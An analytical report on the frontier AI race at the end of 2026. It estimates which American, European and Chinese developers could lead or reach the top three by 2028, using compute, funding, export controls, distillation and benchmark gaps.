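At the start of 2026, FutureSearch forecast which lab would lead at the end of the year. Its forecaster ranked five US labs on models, data, compute, talent and automated research. Google had the best average rank at 2.0, followed by Anthropic at 2.6, OpenAI at 2.8, Meta at 3.6 and xAI at 4.0. The forecaster still picked Anthropic, expecting talent and automated research to matter more than chips and data.

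Anthropic did lead the Artificial Analysis index at the start of December, while Google, the favourite on the plain average, was third. One correct pick from three plausible ones is modest support for the forecaster's weighting. FutureSearch's larger mistake was to consider only American labs. In July, Moonshot was ahead of three of the five it had considered.

Forecasts of compute and training costs have held up reasonably well. AI 2027 predicted that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips. Steady growth at that rate implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million were running then. AI 2027 also predicted that the two or three largest developers would each end up with 15–20% of the total. OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025, so compute would have to become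 more concentrated to match that forecast. In 2024, Epoch AI predicted that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which looks about right.

In late 2025 Musk said that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure, and his company SpaceXAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported on 7 December that it still wasn't out (*Grok 5，究竟能有多强？*, 2026).

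### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta is the stronger of the two. It released Muse Wonder on 12 October, and the model's score put Meta roughly two to four months behind the leaders. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model as "the next step on our scaling ladder" towards "personal superintelligence", so larger versions are presumably coming. Before the release, Zuckerberg pledged billions of dollars and aggressively poached researchers, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

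Meta's new Hyperion data centre in Louisiana should keep the company competitive without giving it a lead in compute. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, nearly four times what Meta's lab was using at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling every year, and one more year of that growth would take it to about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026. Meta's advertising and social media businesses will also need some of Hyperion's capacity.

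Meta doesn't need its models to make money soon, which gives it an advantage over every start-up. But it could fail again as it did with Llama 4, which was a weak model even though Meta had the money and chips. Meta has perhaps an even chance of reaching the top three before the end of 2028.

SpaceXAI has less momentum. It released Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and was still testing versions of Grok 4.8 in early December. Asked on 10 November whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said it couldn't, called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, and predicted that Grok 5 would surpass it, perhaps in two or three months. Even if he is right this time, Opus 5.5 was already out in October, so a model that only just beats it in January or February will be about three months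 behind, or more.

There are still reasons to expect a large improvement from Grok 5. Musk said in April that SpaceXAI was training seven models at once on Colossus 2, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. 凤凰网 reports that the company spent six to eight months rewriting its training and inference software, with help from engineers who had worked on Starlink and Starship. SpaceX also plans to train Grok 5 on 25 years of its own engineering data, which could make the model unusually good at engineering but would help less with the office and coding tasks that dominate the indices.

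Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data centre, with an estimated 1.5 million H100e, but Grok doesn't get all of its capacity. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips, some of them at Colossus 2. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the contract could be worth tens of billions of dollars over three years. Renting out chips brings SpaceX steady income, while Grok would have to win customers who currently have better models to choose from. If Grok 5 disappoints, SpaceX may decide to rent out its chips rather than use them for Grok. SpaceXAI has perhaps a one-in-three chance of a top-three place by the end of 2028, which is lower than Meta's.

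### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia can afford to develop frontier models but have not produced one. In July 2026, six developers had models that scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, and none of these three was among them.

Suleyman's lab at Microsoft released its first large language model built entirely in-house, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. The lab had trained it on about 15,000 H100s, when xAI already had more than ten times as many chips. That November, Suleyman announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that stays under human control. An agreement with OpenAI had just freed Microsoft to pursue that goal on its own.

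The same agreement gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, so Microsoft can sell frontier AI without training any. Amazon is in a similar position with Claude. It makes its own Nova models, and released a second generation in December 2025, but it also earns money as Anthropic's supplier and shareholder. For both companies, a frontier lab would reduce the harm from losing a partner. That is a weaker motive than Google's or OpenAI's, and the lab would have to compete with cloud customers for chips. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

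Nvidia has the best access to chips of any company, since it designs them, and it has a large research staff. It publishes open-weight models under the name Nemotron. The Nemotron 3 family, announced in December 2025, includes a model of about 500 billion parameters. Releasing free models helps Nvidia sell chips to more companies, but a closed frontier model would compete with its largest customers. Nvidia has more to gain from investing in other companies trying to reach the frontier, and it has done so with several.

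Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia could change its mind and reach the frontier faster than xAI did, because each already has chips and data centres running. The quickest way would be to buy a start-up or hire its staff. Microsoft has the strongest reason to try, since its relationship with OpenAI is loosening, and it has perhaps a one-in-five chance of coming within three months of the best model by the end of 2028. For Amazon and Nvidia, the chance is closer to one in ten.

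### Mistral and the new start-ups

| Company | Models | Known funding | Compute | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025), open-weight | €1.7 billion in September 2025 | trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200s | AI that European firms and governments can run themselves |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Mini (November 2026), open-weight | $2 billion in July 2025 | Nvidia deal for at least 1 GW | AI that users can adapt |
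| Safe Superintelligence | none released | $3 billion by April 2025 | Google TPUs, amount undisclosed | superintelligence, with no products before it |
| Reflection AI | none near the top of the index | $2 billion in October 2025 | about 0.1 GW, rented | open-weight frontier models |
| Discovery Loop | none released | Google is an investor, amount undisclosed | Google Cloud, amount undisclosed | automated research |

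Mistral is the oldest of these companies and the only European one. It has revenue, and European governments want an alternative to American suppliers, so it may do well as a business without being near the frontier. It trained its flagship on H200s, which perform no more operations per second than H100s, so its cluster had one five-hundredth of the computing power of Colossus 2. Mistral is building its own data centres in Europe, but their capacity is in the tens and hundreds of megawatts, while the leaders' is in gigawatts. Its gap with the leaders also grew by about 13 months in a year and a half, so it fails all three comparisons.

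Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, has the most ambitious compute deal. Its latest model, Inkling 2 Mini, scored 20 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The score understates the lab's ability, because the model is small and performs well for its size. It is a "looped" transformer, which runs its intermediate results through the same layers several times to get more use out of each parameter.

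Whether Thinking Machines can reach the frontier depends on whether it gets chips running under its Nvidia deal. FutureSearch expects it to have about 0.7 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2028, because it still has to raise the money. OpenAI had nearly three times as much at the end of 2025.

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest to judge because it publishes almost nothing. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started it in 2024. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt-year, the $3 billion it had raised by April 2025 would pay for one gigawatt for about four months. It has no users to serve, so it can spend all of that on research. The company could succeed only if Sutskever has found a method that needs much less compute than everyone else's. Outsiders can't tell whether he has, and they can't measure the company's distance from the frontier because it hasn't released a model.

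Reflection AI agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for Nvidia's GB300 chips through 2029. The total is more than $6 billion, three times what Reflection raised in October 2025, so the company will need later investors to cover it. All its known contracts together give it 0.08 to 0.12 GW of computing capacity, according to FutureSearch, or about a twentieth of what OpenAI had a year ago. FutureSearch thinks a larger company might hire Reflection's whole team.

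Discovery Loop has the strongest founders. They include the former Gemini leaders Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, and Sanjay Ghemawat, who built much of the software that Google's data centres run on. Sundar Pichai wrote that Discovery Loop would try to "accelerate discoveries" in machine learning, engineering and science, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). It could build its research tools on Gemini instead of training a frontier language model. Google reportedly supplies its compute for at least the first year, and since Google already funds Anthropic, it has little reason to fund another direct competitor to its own lab.

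Two more European start-ups are worth watching. David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs in Paris. Both companies are pursuing methods other than ordinary language models. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Ineffable will have 0.11 GW of compute at the end of 2028. AMI has not published any figure for its compute.

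Each of these companies probably has less than a one-in-ten chance of coming within three months of the best model by the end of 2028. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that at least one of them will, most likely because a much larger company pays for its compute. If that larger company also took control, a list of developers should credit the parent.

### Are the leaders pulling away?

Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests they are. Anthropic's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to more than $11.5 billion a year later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so it can now pay for compute that it once needed investors to fund. Its models also do more of its research. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an internal index in which the share of measured model R&D led by Claude grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still set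 and supervise the tasks.

The leaders have also become more secretive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic's research speed. Anthropic did so on the grounds that the information could speed up other developers, which suggests it thinks it knows things they don't.

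The opposing argument is that followers can skip many of the experiments that make up most research spending, because they can learn what works from papers, rumours or the behaviour of a stronger model. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share is 23%, compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai's is only 12%, so the evidence is thin.

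Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change companies. OpenAI and Anthropic gained senior Google researchers in June, and Meta rebuilt its lab largely by hiring from rivals. Open-weight models give every newcomer a strong starting point for free. Competition has also cut prices. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5.

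Both arguments can be right, because the cost of matching an existing model falls each year while the cost of matching the newest models rises. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so a training run that costs $1.1 billion today should cost about $500 million in two years. But the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, so the cost of a frontier run should multiply by about 3.4 each year (5 divided by 1.49), close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI reports.

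The low cost of catching up therefore leaves many companies about a year behind and few at the front, unless progress at the front slows. In the six weeks to mid-July, the number of developers above 50 points rose from two to six, and the followers seemed to be winning. But by October, Benaich was calling the frontier "a three-lab race", and the November releases didn't change that. The leaders now have the advantage, though a good Grok 5 or a larger Muse model could reverse that within months.

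### Government projects

No Western government trains a frontier model today. A government counts as a developer only if a team it controls does the training, not if it buys access to Gemini or tests other people's models. The best-known public effort in Europe is Apertus, which Swiss universities released in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, one eightieth of Grok 4's training compute.

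Electricity isn't the main obstacle to building a data centre for a frontier lab in France or Britain. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW of AI data centres would take half of France's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's. One gigawatt would take only about 2% of France's or 3% of Britain's, and would be enough to host one lab at the scale Anthropic had reached by the end of 2025. The European Union's planned "AI gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips each, would be several times smaller than that and are meant to serve many users. Companies also own most of the world's large AI clusters, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. The quickest way for the US government to become a frontier developer would be to take control of an existing lab, which would change who is responsible for that lab's models but not the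 number of frontier developers.

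## Which Chinese developers could reach the frontier

Moonshot is the Chinese developer most likely to join the leaders, because its Kimi K3 model came within about five weeks of the best model in July 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba have far more money but haven't come as close. Chinese developers rely on American technology. They rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and at least some appear to train on the answers of American models. By late 2026 the US government and the American labs were restricting both practices. A Chinese developer might still take first place before the end of 2028, but probably none will.

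### How large the gap is

Epoch AI found that every record on its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 belonged to an American model. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In spring 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

Since then the gap has narrowed and widened again. Moonshot's K3 nearly reached the frontier in July, but its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was roughly two to four months behind in October and three to five months behind by early December, as American labs kept releasing models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

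The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a Claude model from February on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks, so it was four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

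Other analysts give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the state newspaper China Daily (2026), put it at about 3%.

| Period | What was compared | Gap |
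|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Chinese and US models, Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average |
| Spring 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI's index | 4 months on average |
| June 2026 | Chinese and US models, Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| Summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the leader, Artificial Analysis | about 5 weeks |
| October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
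| Early December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leader, Artificial Analysis | 3–5 months |

### Why the measures disagree

Percentage gaps are the least useful of these figures because they depend on an index's arbitrary scale. In April, Kimi K2.6 scored 4% below the best model on Epoch AI's index and was five months behind. In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 21% below the best model on the Artificial Analysis index but was only two to four months behind.

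Measuring the lag in months can also mislead, because the record rises in jumps. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, just below the 150.0 that GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 the same month, a level the record had passed only five months earlier. The difference between the two models' scores is far smaller than the margin of error, but it changes the lag from eight months to five.

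AISI's results suggest that open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer, so an index full of short questions will show a smaller gap. Some of the best Chinese models, including ByteDance's, are closed, so a comparison of open-weight models leaves them out.

The fairest way to decide which developers to list is by how far they lag on a broad index. By that measure, the best Chinese developer is three to five months behind at the end of 2026. That is too far behind to count among the leaders, though one good release could change that.

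### The five main developers

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are separate companies. Qwen and Seed come from teams inside Alibaba and ByteDance, so each team should be listed with its parent company, as with Google and Meta.

| Developer | Ownership | Model | Release policy | Annualised AI revenue, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro | K3 open-weight, with limits on resale | $1 billion |
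| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong | GLM-5.4 | Open-weight up to at least GLM-5.3 | $1.8 billion |
| Alibaba | Listed group | Qwen 3.8 | Some models open-weight, some closed | $2.4 billion |
| DeepSeek | Start-up that grew out of a hedge fund | V4 Pro, August edition | Open-weight | $0.5–1 billion |
| ByteDance | Private group | Seed 2.0 | Mostly closed | $4 billion |

凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), citing the Rhodium Group, reports that Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026. Alibaba held about 36% of Moonshot in 2024. Later investors have probably diluted that stake, but Alibaba still has an interest in a rival to Qwen, much as Google does in Anthropic. Moonshot depends heavily on computing power outside China. The company has told people that without this computing power, the usual six months between its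 major releases could stretch to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Z.ai began at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It listed on the stock market in January 2026, according to *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* The US government had put it on a trade blacklist a year earlier, so American companies need a licence to sell it technology. On an Artificial Analysis test of office automation, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 62%, third behind GPT-6 Astra's 69% and Grok 4.6's 67%. Its successor, GLM-5.4, came out on 23 November and has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but The Business Times reports that it may not appear until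 2027.

Alibaba has its own cloud business and designs some of its own chips. It also used Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times. Its largest Qwen 3.8 model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. The model scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index in September, when the leaders scored 53. Z.ai's small GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42. Alibaba doesn't lack resources, so its problem is more likely to be research or priorities.

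Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is valued at $74 billion and plans to list in Shanghai. DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training, a high share for a company with so many users. Even so, its V4 Pro model scored 36 in September, behind the best models from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba.

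ByteDance is the hardest of the five to judge, because it rarely publishes its main models and none of the rankings above includes one. It released Seed 2.0 in February 2026 and has had plenty of time to replace it. ByteDance has more revenue than any of the other four, and its chatbot, Doubao, has about 380 million monthly users. It can also pay for AI out of its profits from apps and advertising. Its Seedance video generator is among the best in the world, which shows strong research but is weak evidence of how good its language models are.

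Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points to newcomers beyond these five, such as the food-delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi. Within a year of its first release, Xiaomi's MiMo accounted for nearly a fifth of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Traffic measures popularity, and cheap models do well on OpenRouter, so this is weak evidence that Xiaomi is near the frontier.

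### Chips and export controls

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It still bans sales of the most advanced ones, although President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the older H200 to approved Chinese customers. The controls applied to shipments, so Chinese companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

The US government moved to close that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works.

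- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies "significant" compute.
- Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

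The rule's threshold for "significant" is low, at 12 million in total processing performance (TPP) summed across the chips. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 25% utilisation, that many chips would need about six months to pre-train Kimi K2 and years to pre-train a much larger model.

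A Chinese company could stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected data centres, but training one model across them would be slow. Enforcement is a bigger uncertainty. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to protect relations with Beijing, and he could make similar allowances again. The rule already seems to be affecting the market, though. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

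Losing overseas compute would widen the gap by making releases less frequent, even if each new Chinese model were as good as before. A model that comes out one month behind the leader is seven months behind when its successor arrives six months later, so the average lag is about four months. If the successor takes a year, the average lag rises to seven months.

Chinese chips are a partial substitute for Nvidia's. Gul reports that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0, released in June, entirely on Chinese hardware, and Z.ai did the same with an image model in January. But the Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. Epoch AI read more than 1,600 job postings from six Chinese developers and concluded that the developers still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives.

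Supply is the larger problem. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each is about 80% as fast as an H100, so together they would match about 480,000 H100s. Broadcom shipped TPUs with that much computing power about every three weeks in the third quarter of 2026. Other Chinese chips add to Huawei's total, but not enough to close the gap.

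China has abundant electricity. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs expects the country to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, roughly three times the projected demand of all the world's data centres. Spare power lets Chinese companies make up for less efficient chips by running more of them, but only if they can get enough.

### Revenue and investment

Six leading Chinese developers (the five above and MiniMax) together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) gives the totals as $11 billion and $105 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models, leaving out much of the revenue AI brings to their other businesses, and because estimates for DeepSeek differ by a factor of two.

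Publishing a model's parameters makes it harder to earn money from the model, as 张 explains in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an account of Epoch AI's research. On 26 August, Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter and published its parameters. Within a day, 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the traffic fell from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

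Moonshot has responded with a licence that requires any company that sells access to K3 and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot is reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. It's unclear whether courts would enforce the licence, because it isn't settled in law who, if anyone, owns the copyright in a model's parameters.

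Investors have made up for some of the missing revenue. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. The 2026 total is about half of OpenAI's compute budget for the year.

The gap in total investment is similar. Rhodium estimates that Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, against about $800 billion for data centres in the US. The big Chinese groups are also running short of spare cash. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, down from 170 billion a year earlier. State-backed funds supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, and the government could increase that if it decided a lead was worth the cost.

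### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). A developer that owns both can train the student to copy the teacher's probability for every possible next token. A rival usually sees only the teacher's text, so it sends the teacher many prompts, keeps the good answers and trains the student on them. The training procedure is the same as in pre-training, but the text is far more useful because it consists of worked solutions to problems the rival chose.

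DeepSeek showed how well this works in January 2025, when it used its R1 model to write about 800,000 examples and trained a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters on them. The Qwen model scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 79.8%. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone.

American labs say Chinese rivals distil their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot's total is four times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its R1 experiment. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek since early 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic argued that unauthorised distillation was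 helping China close the gap and called for tighter export controls, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

DeepSeek denied in 2025 that R1 had learned to reason by copying OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its training text came from the web, which contains answers written by other companies' chatbots. Moonshot attributes K3's strength to more efficient training. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to reporters' questions about the delay to GLM-5.5.

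Neither side is neutral, since Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from restrictions on their competitors. The best evidence that distillation matters comes from a person familiar with GLM-5.5, who told reporters that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the model's delay. If that's right, Z.ai was relying on American models' answers to train its flagship. But the claim rests on a single anonymous source, and chip shortages could also delay the model.

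### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

A student model can beat its teacher on tasks that the teacher sometimes gets right. If a teacher solves a programming problem in 40% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts works is 1 − 0.6^8, or 98%. A developer that runs the code and keeps only working solutions gets correct answers to nearly all such problems, and a student trained on those answers may succeed more often than the teacher did. The method can't supply solutions to problems that the teacher never solves, so a developer needs reinforcement learning or new ideas of its own for those.

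A developer that relies on distillation also falls behind because it can't start until it has access to the teacher model. If collecting the teacher's answers and training on them takes three months, the student model is released at least three months after the teacher, and by then the American lab may have released something better.

Distillation alone therefore can't put a developer in the lead, but a company that gets most of its post-training data that way has more compute left for original research. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro ranked first on one of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index in October, matching or passing every American model on that test.

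tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the US, through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. On this view, the gap wouldn't simply close if American labs slowed down, because their Chinese followers would have less to copy. Nobody has measured how large each part is.

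### Could a Chinese developer take the lead?

One argument for a Chinese lead is that outsiders have often underestimated these companies. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hadn't expected a Chinese model as good as K3 for at least another six months. There are also many Chinese start-ups, and they have far more money than they had a year ago. Gul thinks that no single Chinese company may ever beat the Americans at everything, but that several could each lead in a different area, as ByteDance has in video. China would then be a strong competitor even if no Chinese developer ranked first overall.

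The case for a lasting gap rests on compute. Chinese developers got close to the frontier with a small share of the world's chips, but they could still rent chips abroad and query American models fairly freely. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes both routes as closing at once. The American leaders' compute is also growing three- or fourfold a year, and AI is speeding up their research. Chinese developers can offset some of this by becoming more efficient, but the leaders can adopt efficient methods too, especially when Chinese developers publish theirs.

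State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* proposes that China will have the lead if one of its developers takes first place on a major broad leaderboard and keeps it through routine updates, which is a reasonable test. No Chinese developer led the Artificial Analysis index in 2026.

| What to watch | Sign of a coming lead | Sign of a lasting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's successor to K3 | Out by early 2027 and within weeks of the leader | Nothing by July 2027 |
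| Z.ai's GLM-5.5 | Out by March 2027, with a score near the top | Further delay, or a score like GLM-5.4's |
| Overseas data centres after 17 February | Licences for Chinese customers, or weak enforcement | Chinese customers lose their contracts |
| Chinese chips | A model near the top that used no Nvidia chips in training | Developers still depend on Nvidia for training |
| Private and long tasks | The same lag as on public tests | A lag that keeps growing |

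The second case is stronger at the end of 2026. If each of the five developers had an independent 5% chance of taking first place by the end of 2028, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. But their chances are not independent, because a single American rule can hurt all five at once, so the chance is perhaps closer to one in six.

A place in the top three is easier to reach. Moonshot has perhaps a one-in-four chance of getting there by the end of 2028, half of Meta's chance, because its models are about as good as Meta's but its access to chips is much less secure. ByteDance has about a one-in-six chance, since it has the money to keep trying and may have better models than outsiders can see. Alibaba's chance is slightly lower, and Z.ai and DeepSeek each have about a one-in-ten chance.
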